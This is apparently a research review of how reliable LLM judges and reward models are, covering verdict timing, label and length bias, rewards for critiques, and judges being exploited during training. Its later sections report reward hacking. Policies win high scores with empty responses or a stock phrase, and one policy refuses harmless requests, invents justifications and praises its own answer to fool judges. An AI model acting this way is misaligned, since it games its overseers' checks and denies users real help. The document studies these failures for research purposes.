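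LLaDA is a diffusion language model. It starts with a row of blank positions, predicts all of them at every step and keeps its most confident predictions. It can therefore fill in the verdict first even when the justification comes earlier in the output. Devasier found that LLaDA fixed its verdict within the first few steps in both the score-first and reasoning-first orders, and wrote the justification afterwards.

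Devasier then prevented LLaDA from filling in the verdict until it had written a certain share of its 64 tokens. Accuracy fell from 86.6% when that share was a quarter, which is mostly formatting, to 79.2% at half and 71.9% at nine tenths. LLaDA often had the right verdict early and reversed it as the justification grew. However, the restriction also changed the order in which LLaDA filled in its output, so some of the loss may come from that rather than from the reasoning itself.

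Two further experiments altered the text directly. In one, Devasier inserted the wrong verdict, kept it unchanged, and had LLaDA write the justification around it. A model classified 44% of the justifications as contradicting the inserted verdict and supporting the right one, 37% as defending the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and 13% as defending it with invented facts. In one example of an invented fact, the claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence contained no dates, but LLaDA wrote that she had been confirmed on September 26.

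In the other experiment, Devasier gave these justifications back to LLaDA, with words such as "true" and "refuted" masked, and had it fill in only the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% with the human-written justifications. The masking probably accounts for part of the drop, because it removed most of the useful words from justifications that supported a claim but left words such as "hoax" in those that refuted one. LLaDA was right on 17.2% of the true claims and 73.4% of the false ones.

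LLaDA's verdict therefore depends heavily on the justification when one is already present, even though LLaDA normally settles the verdict before writing a justification. Altering a justification shows that it can change the verdict, but doesn't show that it did so in an ordinary run.

These results don't apply directly to models that write one token at a time, because such a model can't write the verdict first and then revise it as it adds reasons. If its verdict is fixed early, the output doesn't show it.

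LLaDA doesn't always settle on an answer early, either. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it on mathematics and on arithmetic problems of graded difficulty. It fixed its answer around step 10 when adding three numbers and around step 203 of 256 when working out a nested formula. It almost never got the nested formula right, so fixing the answer later did not mean that it had done the calculation. When the prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, LLaDA lost at most 14% of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-7B, which writes token by token, lost as much as two thirds.

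The written reasoning clearly determined many of Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Devasier's task required much less reasoning because the prompt included the evidence and there were only two possible verdicts. A judge could plausibly reach a verdict on an easy factual claim immediately but depend on its written steps to check a calculation.

### Irrelevant labels and locked evidence

Tapwal and colleagues measured how much irrelevant labels affect a judge. They gave five small open models 1,000 pairs of summaries to compare. In the main tests, the same language model had written both summaries in a pair, so neither was likely to be much better. One had the label "LLM" and the other "TradML", for older software that extracts sentences. Because the texts stay the same, any change from the unlabeled condition is an effect of the labels. They call it the *label-directed shift*:

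shift = max(0, share choosing the favored summary with labels − share choosing it without).

Llama, for instance, chose the first summary in 47% of the unlabeled pairs and in 86% of the pairs where that summary was labeled "LLM".

They tried three prompts. The simplest asks for a verdict and a brief explanation. The second, which they describe as structured reasoning before the decision, adds four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. But the template they print still asks for the verdict first, so it is a score-first prompt with more instructions. The third, *Proof-Before-Preference*, locks the evidence before the judge may state any preference:

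1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the four criteria and quotes the passages that support them. It gives no scores and no verdict.
2. The judge can no longer change the notes. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only the notes.
3. The scores are added up to give the ranking, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

The table gives the shift in percentage points, calculated from the paper's raw counts, which disagree with two of its printed shifts.

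| Judge | Verdict first | Verdict first, with criteria | Evidence locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.0 | 58.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.0 | 55.0 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.0 | 71.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0 | 69.9 | 1.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 49.0 | 66.3 | 0.1 |

Naming the criteria made the judges more sensitive to the labels. Judges given criteria called most unlabeled pairs a tie, but when the labels appeared they mostly chose the summary labeled "LLM". Locking the evidence almost eliminated this shift.

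The locked judges also called 82% to 94% of the unlabeled pairs ties. That was reasonable for these texts, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a judge that always answers "tie" would also have a shift of zero. Some evidence suggests the locked judges did better than that. On the few pairs that Gemma did not call a tie, it chose the first summary over the second by 34 to 29 without labels and by 39 to 36 with them. Tapwal and colleagues don't report separately how well locked judges identify a clearly better summary, so the procedure's effect on accuracy is unknown. The procedure also combines several changes (notes before the verdict, quotations, and scores for each criterion), and no experiment tests them separately.

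With the simplest prompt, Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, both before and after the labels were swapped. If the judges were following the label "LLM", the swap should have reversed their choices. Either the paper's tables count these choices differently from its definitions, or something other than the meaning of the labels influenced the judges. In the second case, the labels still affected the verdicts, but their effect does not show that the judges preferred text written by language models.

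Labels sometimes changed the explanation when the verdict stayed the same. In such cases, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's used language that matched the labels, compared with at most 10% for the other three judges. A reader who saw only one of these explanations couldn't tell that the judge would have given a different explanation for the same verdict under other labels.

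### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Training can worsen the mismatch between reasons and verdicts. The usual reward for reasoning judges depends only on the verdict, so it also reinforces a false criticism of response B if the judge correctly prefers A.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their preferences in writing, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for the 7B RM-R1. On mathematics problems, the same models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. A judge choosing between two responses can be right by chance, whereas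 a wrong derivation rarely produces the right number.

"Flawed" here means too different from the human critique, so a judge's good reason can count as flawed if the annotator didn't mention it. In one of the paper's examples, two messages try to comfort a friend who has lost his job. The annotator objected that one dismissed the friend's feelings, while the judge called the other too somber. The paper treats the judge's point as a quibble that misses the main fault, but that is a matter of judgment. The rate is probably lower when the fault is definite. Mahmud's circuit reviewers identified the real defect in their explanations for about 94% of the bugs they correctly flagged.

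In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether the rationale for a correct verdict identified the relevant error or criterion. On a set of hard pairs, the share of correct verdicts with such a rationale ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, so these figures can't be used to rank the judges.

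A judge can prefer the right response but give a flawed rationale, which *R-Align* (2026) calls *spurious correctness*. The paper found that a high rate of spurious correctness in a judge caused the policy trained with that judge to deteriorate.

### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

To correct wrong reasons, developers can reward the critique separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, *RM-NLHF*, extracts the main arguments from the judge's critique and the human one and measures their overlap with an F1 score, which falls if the judge misses the human's points or adds many others. The reward is

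- −1 if the format is invalid,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 + λ · c if the verdict is right,

where c is 1 if the F1 score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A good critique earns nothing when the verdict is wrong.

Suppose the judge writes four rationales for a pair, all with the right verdict, but only two have sound critiques. If the reward depends only on the verdict, all four get the same reward and the judge learns nothing from them. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as for two right and two wrong verdicts. Any positive λ would give these same advantages.

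Comparing the judge's critique with a human critique works better than asking a model whether the judge's critique is correct. On 49 hand-labeled examples, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly and 86% of the time when it compared the main arguments of the two critiques. But most preference data has no human critiques, so RM-NLHF trains a second model to predict the critique reward for the remaining pairs, and keeps updating it as the judge changes.

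The judge also learned to exploit the critique reward. When the reward counted only how many of the human's points the judge covered, it learned to list many criticisms. When the reward used the F1 score, it learned to repeat the same criticism after long training. The researchers then instructed the comparison model to check for repetition.

With the critique reward, the 7B judge's accuracy averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, up from 61.6% with a verdict-only reward. The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores. The effect on policies was larger. On Arena-Hard, a test with open-ended prompts, a policy trained with the critique-reward judge won 52.3% of comparisons against one trained with the verdict-only judge and lost 39.4%.

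*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) uses a stricter reward, which multiplies the correctness of the verdict by the critique's agreement with human reasons, so a correct verdict gets zero reward if none of the critique's reasons match the human ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single number for the whole critique wastes most of what the human wrote. They train one model to list one to five key points that a good critique of a particular pair should make, and another to label each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each label, the critique's score is

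q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

and a right verdict earns 1 + λq. A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had left out the incorrect point, it would have scored 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75, so a false statement costs more than an omission.

The key points also help when every verdict in a group is wrong, a case from which GRPO normally learns nothing. EnGRICH shows the judge one of its failed critiques with the labels, but not the right verdict, and asks for a revision. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed critique. The judge trains on 60,000 pairs, only 12,000 of which have human critiques, and doesn't need the two helper models after training.

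The table compares versions of the method on Gemma 3 12B. The first column is the average across seven benchmarks, and the second is the share of correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique. GPT-5.5 measured reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones.

| Version | Accuracy | Unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No guided revision | 69.3% | 19.9% |
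| No critique reward | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Key-point writer not updated during training | 66.7% | 23.0% |
| Critique reward and revision only where human critiques exist | 67.4% | 22.1% |

The critique reward reduced unreliable critiques by about a third and raised accuracy by 2.2 points. But more reliable critiques did not always come with more accurate verdicts. When the researchers stopped updating the model that writes the key points, the judge's critiques were more reliable than with no critique reward, but its verdicts were less accurate. Its verdicts were also less accurate than those of a judge trained with ordinary GRPO on verdicts alone, which averaged 67.4% accuracy.

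Some of the improvement in critiques is expected, because the training reward and the test both measure agreement with human critiques from HelpSteer3. Neither EnGRICH nor RM-NLHF tests causal faithfulness, meaning whether the written critique affects the verdict. A judge could learn to write the reasons a person would give even if its verdict were already fixed before it wrote them. Testing for this would require altering the trained judges' critiques and checking whether the verdicts change.

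Li, Wang and colleagues also retrained RM-NLHF on their own data and found almost no benefit over verdict-only training. Its average accuracy was 0.3 points higher with Qwen3-4B and 0.2 points lower with Gemma. EnGRICH gained 3.3 and 2.9 points in the same comparison. The retraining used less data than the original work and different base models, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that RM-NLHF's gain depends on the setup.

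Policies trained with the EnGRICH judge also improved. On IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, the starting policy scored 84.8%. After 100 training steps, the policy trained with the EnGRICH judge scored 87.1%, and the one trained with the verdict-only judge scored 83.7%.

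## Bias towards long answers and other superficial cues

Judges often prefer the longer of two responses, and so do people. This preference is justified when the extra text makes the response better. *Verbosity bias* is the part of the preference that comes from length itself, so measuring it requires separating length from quality.

### Separating length from quality

To test for length bias, an experimenter can pad a response without improving it and check whether the judge prefers the padded version. The 2023 MT-Bench paper did this with answers that contained lists, adding a reworded copy of the list to each answer. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), the weakness of this method is that padding may also change a response's fluency or style.

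Another method uses unedited responses and looks only at pairs that people rated as equally good. *AudioJudge* (2025) applied it to spoken responses, and every judge tested significantly preferred the longer ones. But people who rate a pair as a tie may have missed a real difference that the judge noticed.

A third method fits a regression to a large number of verdicts. In a simplified version,

P(win) = sigmoid(θ + β · d),

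where d is how much longer the tested model's response is than the baseline's, β is the effect of length, and θ is the tested model's advantage at equal length. Suppose the fit gives θ = −0.2 and β = 0.6 per 100 words. When the model's response is 100 words longer, it wins with probability sigmoid(0.4), or 60%. Setting d to zero gives sigmoid(−0.2), or 45%. This *length-adjusted win rate* puts the model behind the baseline, although it wins most of the actual comparisons.

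Dubois and colleagues added a win rate of this kind to the AlpacaEval benchmark in 2024. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), the change made the benchmark harder to manipulate through verbosity and brought it closer to the Chatbot Arena rankings, which come from human votes.

However, the regression adjusts for length whether the extra words are padding or useful detail. If the extra 100 words contained a step missing from the baseline's response, 45% would understate how good the model is. AdapAlpaca, a later variant, instead compares responses of similar length. Its developers argue that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information.

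### Checking the content or counting the points

Reasoning before scoring could either reduce or increase verbosity bias. A judge that reasons first may check what the extra sentences in a longer response contribute and find that they add nothing. Or it may list the merits of each response, find more for the longer one, and prefer it for that reason.

Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B with thinking off and on and found evidence for the first prediction. They adapted their tests from *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which adds a cue that should not matter and checks whether the verdict changes. The table gives consistency, the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

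| Change to the comparison | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Responses swap places | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| "90% of people" prefer one response (*bandwagon* cue) | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| One response has a named source, such as ChatGPT | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| One response has an author from a stated social group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Worse response made longer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

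For the length test, a second model rewrote the worse response in each pair to make it more verbose. Jayarao and colleagues ran this test only on items with checkable answers, from the Chat Hard and Reasoning categories. The averages for the other cues cover all four categories of RewardBench.

Some of these verdicts would have changed anyway because the judge's output was sampled with some randomness. The results with the irrelevant sentence give a rough estimate of how many. On Chat Hard with thinking off, consistency was 84.1% after the irrelevant sentence and 59.5% after the lengthening, a gap of 24.7 points. Thinking reduced the gap to 17.2 points. On Reasoning with thinking off, the lengthening changed fewer verdicts than the irrelevant sentence did, so the gain from thinking on that subset probably reflects steadier verdicts in general. The comparison is approximate because the items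 were not identical.

Lengthening only the worse response also makes the test one-sided. A judge strongly biased against long responses would pass easily, and would fail only if the experimenter also lengthened the better response.

These figures measure consistency, although the caption of the paper's table labels them accuracy. A cue can make a judge change many verdicts and still improve its accuracy. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested false appeals to authority in support of the worse response. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 changed 21% of its verdicts when these were added, but its accuracy rose from 68% to 81%, so about 17% of the verdicts must have changed from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. The paper suggests that the citation may have prompted the judge to check the claim more carefully.

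### A prompt that increased the preference for length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found evidence for the second prediction. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of responses, each with a base response and a longer version meant to elaborate without adding new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. Soumik scored verbosity bias as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer response minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so 0 is neutral and 1 means the judge always preferred the longer response.

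The default prompt asked for a verdict with reasoning. A second prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A third added scores on five criteria to this analysis and showed the judge each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Default | Analysis first | Analysis and criteria, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
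| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Putting the analysis first made four of the five judges choose the longer response more often and left Gemini 2.5 Pro unchanged. Llama's increase was one tie that became a vote for the longer response, while GPT-4o's was 15 such changes. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the response meant to be an expansion was shorter than the base response, so the longer response in those pairs was not a padded one.

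The same prompt made some judges more accurate. Claude's agreement with human preferences rose from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on the adversarial pairs in LLMBar. But the prompt also shifted Claude from slightly preferring short responses to slightly preferring long ones, which a developer choosing prompts by accuracy alone would have missed.

Putting the analysis first also weakened the judges' bias towards Markdown. Soumik paired responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same kind of scale, the preference for Markdown fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Readability can't fully justify a preference that strong. On 30 of the pairs, two human readers chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

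Both predictions may be right, but for different pairs. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, the longer response was also the worse one, so a judge that checked it could find an error. Most of Soumik's pairs had no such error, and a judge that looked for differences would mostly have found that one response was more detailed. This would explain the opposite results, but nobody has tested it on a single judge.

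Neither study isolates the effect of whether the verdict or the rationale comes first. Jayarao and colleagues turned on a trained ability to reason, and Soumik's second prompt asked for the analysis to be more thorough as well as earlier.

A clean test would use a judge without hidden reasoning, keep the padded pairs and the request for reasons the same, and move only the verdict field, as Mahmud did with circuit reviews. It would pad the better response in some pairs and the worse one in others, and repeat some comparisons unchanged to measure random variation.

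### Padded pairs and ordinary pairs

The largest recent study of judges, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), found almost no verbosity bias. It measured the bias on MT-Bench as the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict. This correlation was between 0.0004 and 0.0103 for all 21 judges. Norman et al. advise developers who use standard pairwise prompts to stop treating verbosity bias as a main concern, but caution that another prompt might give a different result.

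All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21. Llama 3.3 70B, which strongly preferred the longer response in Soumik's pairs, had a correlation of 0.0011. The choice of pairs probably explains much of this disagreement. Length is almost the only difference in padded pairs, while ordinary responses also differ in correctness, relevance and tone, all of which can outweigh length.

A correlation this close to zero is still surprising. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons, so even a judge that agreed with them perfectly would show some preference for length. If the better answers in MT-Bench also tend to be longer, an accurate judge should show a clearly positive correlation. The near-zero figures may therefore result more from how Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation than from the judges' preferences.

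The 12 judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, slightly more often than people did. For overall quality, the judges and people differed by 0.2 points when the two responses were within 25% of each other in length. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. Soumik's expansions averaged 2.8 times the length of the shorter responses, well into the range where a gap appears. Content varied along with length in *PRIMEAPE*, so the 9.1-point gap isn't due to verbosity alone.

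*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text by making responses more verbose without changing their meaning. Verbosity biased these judges more than position did, and some strongly favored the verbose versions. Padding can therefore still mislead recent judges, at least when the responses are otherwise equal.

*AudioJudge* found that the preference for length barely affected its rankings of models, because close pairs made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias didn't favor any particular model. Neither condition holds when a benchmark compares a terse model with a wordy one of equal quality, so the bias could affect their ranking.

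Norman and colleagues' study can't show whether reasoning affects these biases. They used one prompt throughout, and they turned off or limited hidden reasoning in most of the models that have it, partly so that the models wouldn't reach the output limit before giving a verdict.

### Reward models and length

RM-Bench measures style bias by varying the style of responses. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each correct and each incorrect response comes in a short version, a long version, and a long version with Markdown. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons and the less elaborate style in Hard ones, so a judge that relies on length or formatting does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

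*ReasonGRM* (2025) lists scores of 86.3% on Easy, 80.5% when the styles match, and 70.4% on Hard for a 32B version of RM-R1, which reasons before giving its verdict. Style still affected this judge's accuracy after it was trained to reason. The 16-point gap between Easy and Hard combines the effects of length and Markdown, since only some of the Hard comparisons vary length alone.

The overall RM-Bench score is a poor measure of style bias because a judge can raise it by getting better at mathematics and code. RM-R1 gained most of its lead over the scalar model INF-ORM in those two areas.

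Scalar reward models write no rationale, so any length preference they have must come from training, and it can favor either longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words), and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). They compared how often each model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one when the correct solution was concise and when it was verbose.

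The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the concise solutions but usually picked the correct solution when it was verbose. Several newer models were instead less accurate when the correct solution was verbose. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the bias towards length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. Jayarao and colleagues' test would have missed such a fault because it lengthened only the worse response.

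A reward model can also favor long responses overall and still penalize verbosity when correctness is equal. On RewardBench 2, rewards from Skywork's 8B Llama model had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length, even though Fein and colleagues describe the model as overcorrected. The better responses may have been longer. A positive or near-zero correlation with length is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has a verbosity bias.

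Fein and colleagues removed part of the bias without retraining. They averaged the model's internal states for verbose correct solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. Before the output layer computes the reward, they replace the internal state h with

h′ = h − (p · h) p,

which removes the component of h along p. For DeBERTa, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. For the Skywork model, which had penalized verbosity, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The same correction could therefore reduce the bias in either direction. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

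Superficial features other than length also affected these models. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, their accuracy at choosing it over a confident wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

### Majority opinion and the appearance of thought

Wang, Lou and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same families on cues other than length. In one test, they told the judges that most people preferred the worse response. Across four sets of human preferences, this lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 21 for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.3 lost 37 points, and a version of it trained on R1's reasoning lost 28.

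The paper concludes that reasoning models are no more robust than ordinary ones and tend to be more vulnerable. Within each family, though, the reasoning model lost less accuracy than the ordinary one. The results support the paper's conclusion only if the comparison includes GPT-4o, an ordinary model that lost just 7 points. The loss depended more on the model's family than on whether it reasoned.

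They also report that reasoning models prefer the response that comes last. R1's accuracy averaged 81% when the better response came second and 70% when it came first. But the gap was three times as large for V3 (89% and 55%), which is not a reasoning model, so reasoning can't be the only cause.

Wang, Lou and colleagues suspect that models treat whatever comes last as the conclusion because deliberation comes before the final answer in their training text. To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. The DeepSeek models, including V3, then preferred the second response more strongly, although the phrase gave no reason to think that response was better.

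## Manipulation of judges by models trained against them

A judge used as a reward faces a harder test than a judge on a benchmark. Benchmark responses are fixed, and usually nobody wrote them to fool that particular judge, but a policy in training writes new responses at every step. If the judge overrates some kind of response, even one too rare to appear in a benchmark, the policy may eventually write one by chance, get a high reward and learn to write more like it.

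Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer, and the flaws were kinds of empty response that some judges accepted as correct. For each kind they computed its

exposure = N · p · a,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the untrained policy's responses that are of this kind, and a is the share of them that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a trick that the policy uses 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards per step. One that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy uses only once in 1,000 responses earns about 0.2. In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, it always started with the one that had the highest exposure. That flaw had the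 highest acceptance rate in only six of them.

Before training, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses were empty in any of these ways, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to write more empty responses. Without that step, the policy did not exploit any flaw in 300 training steps. It also never exploited a flaw on easy problems. GRPO gives a rare success more weight than a common one, so it reinforces an empty response most when genuine attempts fail.

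A policy can also exploit a judge by making ordinary mistakes that the judge fails to catch. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics with judges that gave an immediate yes or no without a reference answer. Under a 1.5B judge, the acceptance rate for a 0.5B policy's answers rose from 68% to 100%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Under a 7B judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. The 7B judge accepted one answer in which a policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less.

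Accuracy was a much worse guide in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs, but the other in only one. The judges probably differed in flaws that an accuracy test rarely exposes, since such a test contains many ordinary wrong answers but hardly any empty ones.

### Score-only and reasoning judges as rewards

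The most detailed comparison of judges as rewards comes from Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. As in their experiment on reasoning effort, they trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges learned to give only the score. Others learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning as well, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

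1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where ŝ is the judge's score and s is the reference judge's. A score three points off still earned 0.89, while an invalid one earned −1.

The judges then supplied rewards for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on new prompts for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the mean of the judge's score distribution. The reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 other prompts to check for improvement.

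Fine-tuning raised the 14B score-only judge's agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 87.8, close to the best reasoning judge's 89.3. A developer who looked only at these figures might reasonably have chosen the score-only judge, which takes far less compute to run.

Most policies trained against score-only judges of every size eventually got the highest possible reward from the judge that trained them, but the reference judge's scores rose for a while and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and raised the peak. Penalties for drifting away from the original policy, at four different strengths, didn't prevent the collapse. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

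### Responses that fooled the reference judge too

The sudden rise turned out to be reward hacking. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from the Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same deceptive strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, invented a justification for refusing, and added text aimed at the judge, including praise for its own response. These responses were useless by any ordinary standard, but the strategy also worked on the judge meant to detect hacking.

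The reference judge's prompt already told it to look for responses written to manipulate the score and to rate them very poorly. Even after Liu and colleagues added warnings about this specific strategy, the judge failed to detect it. The judge also reasoned at length before scoring. In one printed case, it repeated the policy's invented justification as fact in its reasoning, concluded that nothing was adversarial, and gave the response a 9.

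The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below o3's 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, mostly technical questions, it scored only 39.1%. The other two policies didn't do as well.

A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise 8B reasoning judge, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again with deceptive responses. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake requirements the policy had made up for part of the user's request, and then mark down the other response for not meeting them. The deception worked on the hard prompts even though the benchmark tells GPT-4.1 to write its own answer first, then compare the responses and give its verdict last.

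### Equal agreement, different outcomes

Liu and colleagues then varied the judges to find out which part of their training mattered. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the reference judge on ordinary responses and what happened to the policies trained against it.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score-only | 87.8 | Collapse |
| 14B, score-only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapse |
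| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Collapse |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Collapse |
| 8B, low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B, medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 4B, high-effort reasoning | 85.9 | Continued rise |
| 8B, high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | Continued rise |

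Policies hacked the 14B score-only judge even when it had a rubric for each prompt, written by the reference judge, which gave it the highest agreement in the table. Policies also hacked the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone, which reasoned before scoring but had never seen the reference judge's reasoning. An untrained Qwen3-4B with thinking enabled produced very little improvement.

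The judge's size also mattered. Models trained against a 1.7B reasoning judge reached a higher peak score from the reference judge than models trained against a 1.7B score-only judge, and their scores then fell by less, though they still fell.

### More robust, or a closer copy?

One explanation for the difference is that reasoning makes a judge harder to fool. A judge that checks a response before scoring it should be less likely to reward a superficial trick, so the policy has to search for longer. Some results fit this explanation. Policies took longer to get high rewards from the medium-effort judge than from the low-effort one, and longer from the 1.7B reasoning judge than from its score-only counterpart. But policies eventually fooled the high-effort judges, and reasoning did not protect the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone.

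The other explanation is that the reasoning judges copied the reference judge more closely, including its errors. A response that wrongly gets a high score from the copy will then probably get one from the reference judge too, so the reference judge's scores will keep rising as the policy finds such responses. This accounts for the ablation result that is hardest to explain, which is that only judges trained on enough of the reference judge's reasoning produced policies that it scored highly.

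Copying is also a weak explanation in one respect, because on ordinary responses the 4B reasoning judge was no closer to the reference judge than the 14B score-only judge. The similarity would have to appear on the strange responses that policies find late in training. The researchers could test this directly by collecting deceptive responses from all the policies and having every judge score them. The success against GPT-4.1 also suggests that many judges share some blind spots, although GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may have more in common than most judges.

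The two explanations can both be partly right. Reasoning may slow the policy's search, and learning from the reference judge's reasoning may determine which tricks are left to find. Neither explanation supports the simplest reading of the rising scores, which is that reasoning judges train better policies. Showing that would require human ratings, or at least a reference judge that the policies can't fool.

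Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got nearly the opposite result in creative writing. They also trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce a larger judge's verdicts, and the ones that reasoned were more accurate at every size from 0.6B to 14B. But when they used the judges to train policies, the policies trained with score-only judges reached higher peak ratings from the larger judge in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4B judges, a 4B policy reached a peak Elo rating of 961 when trained with the score-only judge and 803 when trained with the reasoning judge. The policy trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501. A reasoning judge taken from partway through its training could also produce a better policy than the finished, more accurate one.

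Raychev and colleagues' reference judge was a 32B model that gave only a verdict. In each study, the judges that did best as rewards had the same format as the reference judge, which fits the copying explanation. The training methods also differed. The score-only judges learned by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, like the reasoning judges that failed in Liu and colleagues' ablation. Raychev and colleagues trained their reference judge on Reddit votes, and it agreed with held-out votes on 79% of story pairs, but nobody checked its verdicts on the policies' stories against human ones. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

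### Responses with no content

Researchers can also test a judge's resistance to manipulation without training a policy, by giving it responses it should always reject. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed training run in which the policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens. In a later sample, 94% of them were the same stock phrase, of the kind that introduces a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked about 90% of these responses correct, even though its prompt included the right answer.

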